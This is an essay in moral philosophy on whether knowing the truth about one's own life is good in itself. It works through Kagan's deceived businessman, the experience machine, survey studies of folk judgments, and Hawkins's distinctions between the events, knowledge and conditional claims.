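# Knowing the Truth About One's Own Life as a Part of Well-Being

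## What does it mean for the truth about your own life to be good for you?

Philosophers of well-being ask what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. They disagree about whether having an accurate picture of that life is good for the person in itself. Much of the disagreement centers on a case that Shelly Kagan, an American moral philosopher, used in his book *Normative Ethics* (1998). A businessman dies content, believing that his wife loved him, his children adored him, his community respected him and he had built a successful firm. All of these beliefs are false, but he never finds out. In the version in Weijers's *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* (2017), his wife was unfaithful, his children and community valued him only for what they could get out of him, and his partner was robbing the firm, which was close to bankruptcy.

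Another businessman might have exactly the same beliefs and feelings as the deceived one, but his beliefs would be true. Both men would enjoy the same anniversaries and take the same pride in the firm. When philosophers describe the two men, most people say that the undeceived man had the better life. If they are right, his life went better because of something neither man could have found by examining how he felt.

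### What "good for you" means

Ordinarily, "well-being" tends to mean health. Philosophers use it more broadly, for how well a life goes for the person living it, and they call anything that makes it go better for that person a prudential good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates the distinction between this and other kinds of value with a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive the money, whether or not it is good for the giver.

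The question of what makes a life good for the person living it is easily confused with other questions about value. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, separates it from what makes a life morally good and from what makes the world better, since some people think the world is no better when a wicked person does well. The businessman case invites both confusions. A reader may be reacting to how badly his wife and his partner treated him, and may also think less of him for living among such people for decades and noticing nothing. Neither reaction is a judgment that his life went worse *for him*, though both can easily be mistaken for one, and Weijers lists them among his reasons for distrusting the case.

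Some things are good for a person only because of what they bring. *The Elements of Well-Being* (Hooker 2015) gives money, medicine and sleep as examples. These have instrumental value, whereas something with intrinsic value is good for a person in its own right. Almost everyone agrees that knowing the truth about one's own life is usually instrumentally good, which makes it rather hard to tell whether it is ever intrinsically good as well.

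Suppose a woman learns that her husband is having an affair a month before she is due to give up her job and move abroad with him. The news is miserable, but it lets her confront him, see a lawyer, keep her job, or make an informed decision to go anyway. Now suppose the knowledge has no practical use. Her husband is dead, the affair ended long ago, none of her decisions depend on it, and, though this is hard to imagine, knowing will make her feel no better or worse for the rest of her life. If she is still better off being right about her marriage than wrong about it, the truth has intrinsic value for her. If not, the truth was valuable only for its effects, as medicine is, and no longer benefits her.

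Something can be intrinsically good for a person and still be outweighed by other things. Heathwood gives the example of someone who badly wants to eat a dish, unaware that it will set off a severe allergic reaction. Eating it is plainly against his interest all things considered, but Heathwood thinks it perfectly sensible to add that, the reaction aside, getting the dish he wanted was good for him. The philosopher Jennifer Hawkins applies the same thought to bad news. On one view that Hawkins (2015) considers in *Well-Being*, learning something terrible about one's life is both a benefit and a harm, and which is larger varies from case to case. So a person can hold that the truth about one's life is good in itself and still keep quiet at a deathbed, as long as she accepts that the dying man's ignorance counts to some extent against staying silent.

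### Three theories and the businessman

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) divided theories of well-being into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective-list theories. Nearly everyone writing on the subject since has started from this division, including its critics.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain, and that other things matter only through their effect on these. Hooker defines pleasures as experiences that people find attractive solely for their experiential quality, so what matters is how a life feels from the inside. He imagines an amateur sleuth who spends her last five years on the case of a missing child and dies wrongly believing she has solved it. Her pleasures were the same as if she had succeeded, so a hedonist concludes that the failure did not reduce her welfare. By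 the same reasoning, Kagan's two men did equally well. Hedonists reach this verdict because it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person except to the extent that he enjoys it, which makes the verdict less harsh than it sounds. They can still object to lies, because in real life deception usually affects the deceived person's experience. Weijers remarks that the hugs of a wife who is cheating will lack some tenderness, and that deception on the scale Kagan describes would hardly go unnoticed. If so, some people who pity the businessman may be imagining him with worse experiences than the story gives him.

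Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are fulfilled. A husband's desire for a faithful wife is fulfilled if she is faithful, whatever he believes or feels. The businessman wanted to be loved and respected, not merely to think he was, so by this standard his life went much worse than his counterpart's. Parfit saw that the theory needs a limit. He imagines meeting a stranger with a disease that people believe to be fatal, strongly wanting the stranger to recover, and never hearing that he did. It is implausible that the recovery made Parfit's own life go better. He therefore considers a narrower version, the Success Theory, on which only desires about one's own life count. One such desire is the wish not to be deceived by other people. For someone with that wish, a successful deception is bad even if he never discovers it. The businessman very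 likely had this wish too, in which case it was frustrated along with his desires for love and respect. On the Success Theory, however, the truth has this value for him only because he wanted it.

On objective-list theories, several things are good for a person whatever his attitude to them. Perfectionists, whom most classifications count as list theorists, add that these things are good because they perfect human nature. Parfit's sample list of goods includes knowledge, rational activity and being a good parent, and his list of bad things includes betrayal and deception. Hooker's list of goods is shorter: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. The businessman had as much pleasure as the other man, but less friendship, less achievement and less knowledge of things that mattered to him. List theorists will therefore normally agree with desire theorists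 that he did worse, but they disagree about why. Parfit explains the difference: a Success Theorist thinks deception is bad for a person because he doesn't want it, while a list theorist thinks people want not to be deceived because deception is bad for them.

Two of the three families rank the undeceived man higher, but this doesn't settle the matter. Kagan himself has argued for a conclusion that points the other way. *The limits of well-being* (Kagan 1992) is about which facts directly constitute a person's being well-off, and Hawkins reconstructs its argument as follows. An improvement in someone's well-being is a benefit to her. A benefit must involve a change in the person herself, and she is no more than her mind and her body. So only changes in her mind or body, apart from their relations to anything else, can alter how well off she is. The two businessmen are alike in mind and body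 and differ only in how other people act. If the argument works, the deceived man was as well off as the other.

Hawkins does not find this argument decisive, and its weak point seems to be the step about change in the person. That step looks compelling for an event that never affects someone, such as the recovery of Parfit's stranger, but less so for knowledge. Knowledge also depends partly on how a person is related to the world outside her, yet it is far from obvious that gaining it could not benefit her.

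### Why the experience machine is a blunter test

The best-known argument against hedonism, which predates Kagan's case, comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick described a machine that could give a person any experiences she liked, for the rest of her life, by stimulating her brain. It might seem to her that she was writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. She would not know she was in a machine, and it would never break down. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, because people want to do certain things and be a certain way, and the machine provides only the experience of these things. A hedonist seems committed to saying that plugging in would make the person's life go better.

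Some of the reluctance has nothing to do with well-being. A person may feel that she has no right to abandon her children for pleasant dreams in a tank. To set such duties aside, Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), an overview from a research organisation, asks readers to imagine that they are the last person alive and owe nobody anything. Most people are still reluctant, and the main reason they give is that they want to do many things in the actual world.

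That reason shows why the machine is a poor test of the value of truth in particular, since it takes away other things too. The person in the machine has false beliefs about almost everything, but she has also stopped acting, so she hasn't written the novel she seems to have written. Her friends and family there are only appearances. If the engineers changed the design so that she always knew where she was, her picture of her life would be accurate, but she would still have written nothing and have nobody with her. Anyone who still objected to the machine would be objecting, at least partly, to something other than false beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the machine could also be changed to restore some action and company, by letting users make genuine choices and meet one another in a shared virtual world. This makes the machine more palatable, though not palatable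 enough for many opponents of hedonism.

Kagan's businessman comes closer to the case we need. He really did marry, raise children and run a firm, but he was badly wrong about how he stood with the people around him. Hawkins points out, however, that Kagan combined three separate deceptions in one example, about the man's spouse, his friends and his accomplishments. Hawkins also notes that a reader who thinks he did worse than a man whose life was as it seemed may be responding to his ignorance or to the facts he was ignorant of, since the two men differ in both.

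### Knowledge of one's life and knowledge of the world

Philosophers have long counted knowledge among the things that are good. Hawkins traces this tradition from Aristotle through the early twentieth-century British philosophers G. E. Moore and W. D. Ross to the present, and observes that it especially emphasizes theoretical knowledge, such as physics or metaphysics. Her subject is personal life knowledge, by which she means a grasp of the significant facts about oneself and one's life, such as what one has done, who the people around one are and how they feel, and how one's projects have turned out. A person can easily have either kind of knowledge without the other. A physicist may understand the early universe and have no idea that her colleagues dread her.

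Knowing the truth about one's own life may well also differ in value from knowing other truths. Heathwood describes Henry, who reads in a philosophy book that knowledge is one of the basic goods of life, so he masters an entomology textbook. He finds that his vast new knowledge of insects does nothing for him. He does not care about it and never will, and it has no practical use to him. Heathwood expects most readers to judge that Henry gained no benefit. Someone can accept that and still think the businessman lost something by being wrong about his wife, because she was part of his life in a way that insects were never part of Henry's. Hooker, who does put important knowledge on his list, thinks that self-knowledge is a larger element of well-being than knowledge of general truths about physics or biology, and that it is more important to know one's own failings than other people's. But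 he also thinks that learning something true of oneself and everybody else is worth more than learning a truth about oneself alone, so he does not draw a very sharp line between self-knowledge and general knowledge.

Suppose two lives feel the same throughout and have the same later consequences, but in one the person has an accurate picture of her own life, and in the other she does not. Does the accuracy itself make the first life go better for her, even if only in one respect?

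To test whether something is good for people, Hooker imagines two lives that are as similar as possible, except that one contains more of it, and asks which would be more beneficial to the person living it. If the answer is the life with more, he looks for the best explanation, because the candidate may have brought some other good with it. He judges that a life with less important knowledge is worse, and argues that no other good accounts for the difference. Knowledge sometimes reduces pleasure and sometimes damages friendships, and it is no achievement when it comes without effort, so there is no reason to assume that a life with more knowledge must also have more of these other goods. This part of the argument is careful, and it applies fairly easily to knowledge of one's own life. But Hooker gives no argument for his initial judgment that the life with less knowledge is worse. He expects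 readers to see it when they compare the two lives, and a convinced hedonist will see no difference in value between them.

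## Do people judge that a happy but deceived life goes worse?

Philosophers tend to assume that nearly everybody shares the verdict on the deceived businessman. Weijers, who thinks the case proves nothing about well-being, agrees that people who compare the two lives usually prefer the undeceived one. The evidence for such claims has often been thin. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* (Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, 2024) quotes the hedonist Fred Feldman, who was unusually frank about his method. He described some cases of happiness, asked fair-minded readers what they would say about them, and added that his friends and colleagues seemed to agree with him, though he knew this was far from conclusive.

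Experimental philosophers have since asked ordinary people about such cases. They mostly ask people to rate how well a life is going on a scale, whereas philosophers who use the businessman example usually ask only which of two lives is better. The difference matters because someone can prefer the undeceived life and still think the deceived one is only slightly worse.

### A cheerful man whose family despises him

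The experiments closest to the businessman case are by the philosophers Markus Kneer and Dan Haybron. In *Happiness and well-being* (2024), they described a man who feels cheerful and satisfied only because he does not know that his family and friends despise him. Participants rated him both before and after they learned of the deception. They rated how happy he was in some studies, and in others to what extent he was doing well or had a happy life, a good life, an enviable life or a high degree of well-being.

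Participants' use of every one of these terms depended far more on the man's state of mind than on his circumstances. For about two thirds of participants, circumstances made no difference to whether they judged someone "happy". Circumstances had substantially more effect on answers about "doing well", "good life" and "enviable life". In two further experiments, which Bronsteen and colleagues summarise, Kneer and Haybron paired good and bad circumstances with good and bad states of mind. Circumstances again had a sizeable effect on the ratings, but a much smaller one than states of mind.

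Participants gave the man a lower average rating for "doing well" when told of his family's contempt. If most people were hedonists about well-being, the contempt should have made no difference, provided they believed he stayed just as cheerful. But participants also gave his cheerfulness much more weight than they would have if they thought the deception had ruined his life, as some tellings of the businessman story suggest it did. Kneer and Haybron conclude that most people have a purely psychological notion of happiness and regard it as one element of well-being among others. That seems the natural reading, but the lower average does not show that most participants lowered their rating, since a minority who lowered it a lot could have produced the same result.

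Haybron had reported a stronger finding years earlier from informal surveys. According to the blog post *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted*, participants read about a man who thinks everything in his life is going well when it is all going catastrophically badly, and they said that he was happy but did not have well-being. In *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness*, Haybron called his methods primitive and concluded only that hedonism about well-being is probably not a majority view and that people's answers depend heavily on subtleties of wording. This sensitivity to wording is a problem for the whole literature, including the businessman case.

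### Which question are people answering?

Philosophers usually treat "a good life" as another name for well-being, and many readers of Kagan's story will have asked themselves which man had the better life. *The folk concept of the good life* (Kneer and Haybron 2024), a companion paper, suggests that those readers may have been answering a different question from the one philosophers had in mind. In Kneer and Haybron's earlier experiments, deception about betrayal had affected ratings of a "good life" much as it affected ratings of "doing well". But those stories were morally neutral, so they could not show whether people use the two phrases for the same thing. To find out, Kneer and Haybron kept the characters' feelings the same and varied how morally they behaved.

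The final sample was 283 people in the United States. Each read about two characters in one of three settings. In one setting, Simon owns a plantation in the American South of the early 1800s and pays little attention to the cruel treatment of the people he has enslaved, while Bernard is a doctor who has cured many of his neighbours. Both men have close families and a rich social life, enjoy their days and sleep well. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that each man "is happy", "is doing well" and "leads a good life".

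Kneer and Haybron measured the gap between the good and the bad character in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The gap was 0.36 for happiness, 0.43 for doing well and 1.02 for leading a good life. The two smaller gaps came entirely from about a quarter of the participants. The great majority rated the slave owner just as happy as the doctor and as doing just as well, but most of them denied that he led as good a life, and on average they placed his life near the midpoint of the scale. For roughly a third, immorality didn't affect "good life" ratings either, so some people seem to use the phrase in the philosophers' way.

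Nobody in this experiment is deceived, so it provides no direct evidence about deceived lives, but it helps in interpreting the evidence that does exist. Someone who says that the businessman had a less good life than his counterpart may be judging everything that matters in a life, including morality. "Doing well" is a safer phrase, because a man's own wrongdoing hardly affects whether most people think he is doing well. In his version of the businessman case, Weijers asks which life one would or should prefer. That question is at least as broad as asking who had a "good life", and probably broader.

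Bronsteen and colleagues used the wording that philosophers use to define well-being. They asked 1,253 people, recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, "How well did Richard's life go for him?", with 7 meaning "very well". Richard was a painter, an investor or a soccer player. They varied one of three things, his happiness, his achievements or whether he had the career he wanted, and tried to keep the other two fixed. Each participant read only one version. The average ratings were as follows.

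| What varied in Richard's life | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How happy he was | 3.9 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| How much he achieved | 5.4 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| Whether he had the career he wanted | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.5 |

Happiness made the biggest difference, but the middle row is more relevant to hedonism. In the painter version, Richard loves painting, doesn't care about recognition and has a very happy life, whether he ends up world-famous or almost unknown. A hedonist should rate the two lives the same, and so should anyone who thinks that all that matters is getting what one wants. Participants, however, rated lives of low achievement 1.3 points lower. Bronsteen and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have assumed that fame made Richard happier, although each story described his happiness more than once.

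In a second study, 1,128 people read about someone who had one good thing and lacked another. Jenny, for instance, either teaches ballet in a small town and enjoys her days, or is a celebrated ballerina in Paris who feels bad all day. Characters who were happy without getting what they wanted averaged 5.6, and those who were happy without much success averaged 5.0. Successful but unhappy characters averaged 3.9, and those who had what they wanted but were unhappy averaged 3.7.

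These figures don't show exactly how much more happiness matters, because nobody can say whether cheerful Jenny is as happy as famous Jenny is successful. Bronsteen and colleagues therefore rely more on a statistical analysis of how each participant perceived the character. In the comparison of happiness with success, perceived happiness predicted the well-being rating more than twice as strongly as perceived success did.

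Like the plantation study, these experiments use stories that involve no deception. But they make the result about the despised man less surprising, because they show that people give some weight to things other than feelings when they judge how well a life goes.

### The experience machine put to the public

Experimenters have tested Nozick's experience machine more often than the businessman, and the results look more lopsided. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84 percent of participants in a 2014 study by Weijers were averse to plugging in when they read Nozick's original version, and 71 percent were averse when they read a shorter version by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven. Some participants may have refused because the original version requires the user to unplug every two years, which a person might reasonably expect to be unpleasant. Nozick's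 1989 version avoids this problem by offering a choice between a whole life in the machine and a whole life in contact with reality.

A more serious problem is that the participants already have a life outside the machine, and people tend to prefer what they already have. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argued that this status quo bias best explains why most people refuse. In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard tested this idea by telling participants that their present lives were already a simulation and asking whether they wanted to unplug. If people cared so much about contact with reality, they should have wanted to leave, but he found that people tend to prefer the life they are in. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still defends the status quo explanation and adds risk aversion as another reason people refuse the machine.

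The inverted case, which asks people to imagine that they are already in the machine and could leave, keeps the bias toward the familiar but makes it favour the machine. If that bias were the whole explanation, people inside should be as reluctant to leave as people outside are to enter. If they are less reluctant, that is some evidence that reality matters to them. Someone who stays may also be thinking of the friends and work she would lose, and may still believe that the simulation was in one respect bad for her. Other philosophers have run further studies in reply and argue that the biases do not explain why people refuse to enter the machine.

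In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared the machine with two less invasive offers, a pill that produces pleasant experiences and a pill that improves a person's functioning. Participants were more willing to take the pills than to enter the machine, so part of the resistance seems to concern the machine itself, or how completely it would cut a person off from her present life. That makes the 71 percent a poor estimate of how many people think false beliefs are bad for them. The machine also takes away action and company, and participants were asked what they would choose for themselves, which they may have answered without thinking about well-being.

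### The hedonist's explanation

Hedonists can accept all of these ratings and deny that they are evidence against hedonism. On their account, people react against deceived lives for reasons that have nothing to do with whether deception is bad in itself. Weijers has developed this explanation in most detail for the businessman. He relies on a familiar view from psychology, in which a quick, unconscious process produces a gut feeling and slower reasoning then supplies a justification. The quick process draws on past experience and does not reliably follow the stipulations of a thought experiment. A reader can sincerely accept that the businessman never found out, while her gut feeling still reflects what usually happens to people whose wives cheat on them. Weijers points out that we discovered all the deceptions we remember from our own lives.

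Weijers also objects to the choice itself. When two lives feel exactly the same and one also has the truth, a person gives up nothing by choosing the one with the truth. Weijers calls this the freebie problem. Suppose a woman is 95 percent sure that only experience matters, but thinks that, if she is wrong, an undeceived life would be better by the equivalent of twenty units of happiness. Choosing the undeceived life then gives her an expected gain of one unit. Any reasonable person who is less than completely certain of hedonism should make the same choice, so it reveals very little about what that person believes. Weijers notes that the same kind of choice can be used against other theories. Someone who thinks that only truth, beauty and friendship are good for people should still pick a happy life over a sad one when both contain the same amount of all three.

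The philosopher Eden Lin, whose view Weijers is answering, thinks that choosing the life with the extra shows that the extra has some value. Weijers seems right about choices of this kind, but his objection is much weaker against the ratings. The people who read about Richard each saw only one life, so they had no free extra to take. Participants who rated the despised man twice did see the contrast, but they were judging how he was doing and could leave their answer unchanged if they thought the news irrelevant. Most of them apparently left it unchanged when asked whether he was happy.

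That last result also weakens the suspicion that readers imagine the deceived man feeling worse. If they had imagined him sensing some coldness from his family or feeling vaguely uneasy around them, they should have rated him less happy after learning of the deception. Most apparently did not, so they seem able to accept that a man can feel fine while everyone around him despises him. The comparison between "happy" and "doing well" draws partly on different studies, so it would help to know whether the people who left their "happy" ratings unchanged also lowered their "doing well" ratings.

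The risk of discovery is harder to exclude. A person can be happy today and still not be doing well, in the ordinary sense, if he is about to lose everything, and a man whose whole family despises him is in a precarious position. Kagan's businessman dies without finding out, so his case is less open to this problem, but Weijers doubts that readers' gut feelings take this into account.

Pity and moral disapproval may also distort people's judgments, and the story of the despised man excludes them no better than Kagan's does. The plantation study is partly reassuring, because most participants kept their moral opinion of Simon, a slave owner, out of their judgment of how well he was doing. People may also be able to do this for a man with a treacherous family. But the businessman is a victim, and pity for a victim may well affect judgments of his welfare more than disapproval of a wrongdoer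 like Simon does. A better test would use someone who is mistaken without having been lied to, such as Hooker's amateur sleuth, who dies wrongly believing that she has solved her case.

Weijers tries to deal with most of these problems by rewriting the story. Jenny and Fred are happily married atheists, and Jenny's favourite pastime is talking with Fred about the flaws of religion. Fred becomes a believer but hides it because he thinks the truth would spoil these conversations for her. His new faith celebrates marriage and makes him a more attentive husband. He leaves no evidence of it, and the couple die together in an accident. In the alternative life, Fred takes up an online game instead of religion and hides nothing, and the marriage has its normal ups and downs. Weijers asks which life is better for Jenny, setting moral considerations aside.

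In this version, the deceiver means well, the victim is not obviously wronged or foolish, discovery is very unlikely, and Jenny is now somewhat less happy in the undeceived life. Weijers acknowledges that readers still cannot unlearn the fact that there is a deception, which remains a problem for the case. He presents the case as an argument and gives no survey results for it.

Even if nearly everyone chose the deceived Jenny, this would support hedonism less than it might seem. She has a better relationship as well as more pleasure, and an objective-list theorist counts a good relationship as a benefit in its own right. Her false belief is also about her husband's religion, whereas the businessman was wrong about whether anybody loved him. And when people must weigh happiness against truth, choosing the deceived Jenny shows only that they gave happiness more weight, so someone who thinks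 that knowing the truth about one's life is good in one respect can consistently choose her. It is too easy to favour the truth when both lives are equally happy, but making one life much happier can hide whatever small value the truth has. A more informative study would vary the extra happiness to find out how much people require before they switch, or have separate groups each rate only one Jenny.

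The hedonist's remaining explanation is that people are following a rule of thumb. Knowing where one stands with other people is nearly always useful, so people come to dislike deception as such, and they still dislike it in the rare imaginary case where it does no harm. None of these study designs controls for this, and it is hard to see how one could, because every participant has learned the rule. But the same argument can be used against almost any value. One could also say that people prize pleasure because pleasant things, such as food and rest, have usually kept them alive. Hedonists would not accept that this history shows pleasure to be worthless in itself, so they need a reason to treat the two cases differently. They may say that the value of pleasure is obvious to anyone who feels it, but that is a separate argument, which the surveys do not support.

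Some explanations of this kind are easier to test. Earlier experiments had found that people call immoral characters less happy, even when the story describes their feelings as excellent. Kneer and Haybron suspected that readers could not believe that a child abuser was at peace with himself. When they used wrongs that the character's own society approved of, the effect disappeared for most participants. A hedonist who expects the same result for deceived lives could run a similar experiment with a believable and kindly deception, using the story Weijers has already written.

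### What could a majority show?

Surveys can test the claim that nearly everyone shares a verdict about the deceived man. They give some support to philosophers who say that most people think he is doing less well. But they also show that people give his happiness more weight than do philosophers who claim to speak for them and treat it as almost irrelevant.

What follows about well-being itself is less clear. Bronsteen and colleagues write that no good philosopher would simply defer to survey participants, but that most would agree ordinary intuitions are relevant data. How relevant they are depends partly on one's theory. Some philosophers hold that nothing can be good for a person unless she does or could care about it, so for them it matters a good deal what people care about. An objective-list theorist can more easily say that the public is wrong, although a list of goods that no actual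 person cares about would be rather pointless. The data leave enough room for disagreement that the four coauthors are divided over Nozick's argument against hedonism. Leiter accepts it, Bronsteen and Masur reject it, and Tobia is undecided.

These findings also may not represent what people in general think. The participants in the plantation study were all Americans, and Kneer and Haybron warn that "good life" may not have an exact counterpart in other languages. Surveys also don't always find a single popular view. *Self-Deception* (2024), a study of how laypeople understand that concept, found competing intuitions about it, and similar splits have appeared on other philosophical questions. An appeal to common sense cannot resolve a dispute when people's intuitions about it are divided.

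Participants who lowered their ratings of the cheerful man may have been responding to his ignorance or to his family's contempt for him. The experiments do not separate the two. Hawkins noticed this problem in the businessman case, and it is the largest gap in the evidence about the value of truth.

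## Does the harm lie in the false belief or in the facts it hides?

The case of a woman whose husband is secretly unfaithful is ambiguous in the same way as the businessman's. Two things are wrong with her life, since her marriage isn't what she wanted it to be and she is mistaken about it. Hawkins argues that all the standard cases against hedonism share this ambiguity, and that philosophers have routinely overlooked it.

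The ambiguity remains even in a tidier example. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, adapts a comparison from the philosopher Roger Crisp. Molly and Polly are identical twins. Molly lives happily in the real world until she is 100. Scientists connect Polly to an experience machine at birth, and she has the same experiences as Molly for the same hundred years. Nobody has to choose whether to plug in, so status quo bias has no obvious way to affect the verdict. Anyone who thinks Molly had the better life has to reject hedonism, but still has to say what Polly lacked. For example, Molly visited Japan, while Polly only had the experience of visiting. Polly wanted to see Japan and never did, and she also wrongly believed that she had been there.

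### Three claims

Hawkins distinguishes three claims about what matters beyond a person's feelings. The events claim is that facts about a person's life can make it better or worse whether or not she knows them. The knowledge claim is that knowing the significant facts of her life is itself good for her, whatever they are. The conditional claim is that facts about her life make it better or worse only if she knows them.

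The knowledge and conditional claims are easy to confuse because knowledge matters on both. Suppose the woman learns that her husband is unfaithful. On the knowledge claim, this is good for her in one respect, since she now understands her own marriage better. On the conditional claim, knowing isn't good in itself. It only allows the infidelity to affect her well-being, and because infidelity is bad, her life gets worse. Hawkins gives the happier example of someone who wanted to run a marathon, did so and knows it. The fact that she ran it seems to add the value to her life, and her knowledge matters only because it gives her access to that value.

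The events and conditional claims contradict each other, but either can be combined with the knowledge claim. Desire theories normally include the events claim, since a desire can be fulfilled without the person hearing about it. Some objective-list theories include it too. If health is good in itself, a woman with a symptomless disease is worse off than she thinks, even if she dies in an accident before it affects her. Hawkins finds this implausible and would rather say health is valuable for what it makes possible. Other philosophers think well-being consists in enjoying or loving things that are really good. Their view is closer to the conditional claim, since it is hard to love something without knowing about it.

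### Delphine and Hillary

Guy Fletcher's *Knowing What's Good for You* (2016) describes two women whose lives help to separate these claims. Delphine believes that she has a wonderful husband and a secure, loving marriage. In fact the police have mistaken her for someone else. Her husband is an undercover officer who doesn't care about her at all, and her friends are officers who pretend to like her so that they can monitor her. Hillary is a research scientist who wants the football club Leicester City to win the league, her peers to recognise her research, and her self-published fiction to do well. All three happen while she is alone on an expedition too remote for news to reach her. When she left, she had excellent evidence that none of them would happen, so she assumes they haven't, and she is very unhappy.

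Hedonists think that Delphine's life is going very well, provided she never finds out, and that Hillary's is not. Desire theorists think the opposite. Fletcher pities Delphine and concludes that things a person doesn't know about can harm her. But Hillary's case makes him doubt that getting what one wants is in itself good for a person.

On the events claim, the sham marriage harms Delphine and the success of Hillary's work benefits her. On the conditional claim, neither is true. Delphine misses the benefit of being loved and knowing it, but the pretence does her no further harm while it lasts. On the knowledge claim, both women lack the same good, even though the truth would be terrible news for Delphine and wonderful news for Hillary.

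Fletcher's two reactions don't fit any one of the claims very well, but Hillary's case is an imperfect test. She is miserable, so a reader may judge that she is doing badly while still accepting that her success is good for her in one respect. Leicester City's title is also hardly a fact about her own life, so Parfit's Success Theory would not count it. A fairer test would be a cheerful Hillary who wants only her research to succeed and will never find out whether it does. It is much harder to say with confidence whether she is better off if it succeeds than if it fails.

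### Four marriages

To show how the claims differ, Hawkins compares four lives that are otherwise identical. In each, the person wants something. She either gets it or doesn't, and either knows this or doesn't. Applied to a woman who wants her husband to be faithful, the cases are:

1. He is faithful and she knows it.
2. He is unfaithful and she knows it.
3. He is unfaithful and she doesn't know it.
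4. He is faithful and she doesn't know it.

We have to imagine, rather artificially, that she feels the same in all four cases. We can then count his fidelity as +10 for her and his infidelity as −10, wherever they matter at all, and count knowing as +4 and not knowing as 0. The numbers are only illustrative, but they make the differences between the claims easier to see.

| | Case 1: faithful, known | Case 2: unfaithful, known | Case 3: unfaithful, unknown | Case 4: faithful, unknown |
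|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events claim | 10 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| Knowledge claim | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional claim | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Events and knowledge | 14 | −6 | −10 | 10 |
| Conditional and knowledge | 14 | −6 | 0 | 0 |

When philosophers compare Kagan's businessman with a man whose life was as it seemed, they are comparing case 3 with case 1. Case 1 scores higher in every row of the table, and only the size of the gap varies, from 4 on the knowledge claim to 24 on the events and knowledge claims together. So even if everyone agreed that the businessman did worse, that would not show which claim is true.

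Comparing cases 3 and 4 is more useful. The woman is ignorant in both, so only someone who accepts the events claim should think her better off in case 4. A survey could have a separate group of people rate each of the four cases. If the events claim describes how people think, the husband's infidelity should lower their ratings about equally whether or not his wife knows. If the conditional claim describes how they think, the infidelity should lower their ratings only when she knows. The main difficulty would be getting participants to believe in a woman who knows about the affair and feels no worse.

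### Would it help her to be told?

Suppose a friend discovers the affair and tells the wife, which moves her from case 3 to case 2. If the events and knowledge claims are both true, the affair had already made her life worse by 10, and learning about it makes her life better by 4. If the conditional and knowledge claims are both true, the affair was not harming her before she was told. She gains 4 from knowing but loses 10 because the affair now harms her, so she ends up 6 worse off. Whether telling her benefits her therefore depends on whether the hidden affair was already harming her. Two people who agree on how good knowing the truth is for her in itself can still disagree about whether she would be better off hearing it.

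Different numbers would change the size of these effects but not the pattern. If the hidden fact was already harming her, telling her doesn't change how bad it is for her, so she gains the full value of the knowledge however bad the news is. If the fact harms her only once she knows it, her net gain is the value of the knowledge minus the badness of the fact. In that case, telling her benefits her when the fact is a minor disappointment but harms her when it is serious. This is a problem for the conditional claim, because people usually think serious facts are the most important to know. These sums leave out the pain of hearing the news and anything she might do with it.

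Hawkins recognises that the conditional claim gives people a motive to avoid unpleasant truths, and makes two replies. The first is that the motive is of little use to the person herself, because she can't tell whether news is good or bad until she has heard it, and avoiding all news would typically make her miss as many good things as bad. This is right when she has no idea what she will find. Suppose her husband is equally likely to be faithful or unfaithful. On the conditional and knowledge claims, finding out is worth 14 if he is faithful and −6 if he isn't, so on average she gains 4. But people often have suspicions. On the same numbers, if she thinks the chance of an affair is above 70 percent, she should expect finding out to make her life worse.

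Hawkins also points out that the knowledge claim can be added to the conditional claim. Bad news would then be both a benefit and a harm, which Hawkins says would largely resolve the problem. This does reduce the problem, since the wife now loses 6 instead of 10, but it removes it only where knowing the truth benefits her at least as much as the bad fact harms her.

The conditional claim also has the odd implication that a husband who conceals his affair perfectly has not made his wife's life worse by being unfaithful, while a friend who tells her about it has. A defender can reply that the husband wronged her without harming her. Still, it seems more natural to say that the friend revealed a harm than that she caused one.

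### Facts that a person never learns

The philosopher Thomas Nagel made a similar observation in *Death* (1970), long before Hawkins drew her distinctions. He thinks the natural view is that people are unhappy to discover a betrayal because it is bad to be betrayed, which makes their unhappiness reasonable. He rejects the reverse explanation, that betrayal, deception and ridicule are bad for people only because it hurts to find out about them. Someone who accepts the conditional claim can agree up to a point, since on that view the affair does become bad for the wife when she learns of it, and she has reason to be distressed. But a woman who discovers a ten-year affair may well feel that those ten years went worse for her than she had realised, which the events claim explains much more easily. A hedonist can only say that she is mistaken, or that she is responding to how her husband treated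 her rather than to how well her life went.

The case for unknown benefits is weaker. Parfit and Hawkins both imagine a parent who can get no news of their children. Parfit's parent, who is in exile, tried to give his children a good start in life. But partly because of mistakes he made in raising them, one child's education leaves him unemployable, another has a breakdown and a third becomes a petty thief. One of the parent's strongest desires was to be a successful parent, so on the Success Theory he has had a worse life, although he never finds out. If an avalanche had killed one of his children, that would not have been bad for him on this theory, because his wish that their lives go well is not really about his own life. Hawkins's parent also devoted herself to raising her children, and they flourish because of it. Hawkins agrees that this is good for the children and that the parent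 would be pleased to know, but finds it strange to say that it benefits the parent. Hawkins adds that she isn't relying on hedonism, because she isn't inclined to think that facts can benefit her only by changing how she feels.

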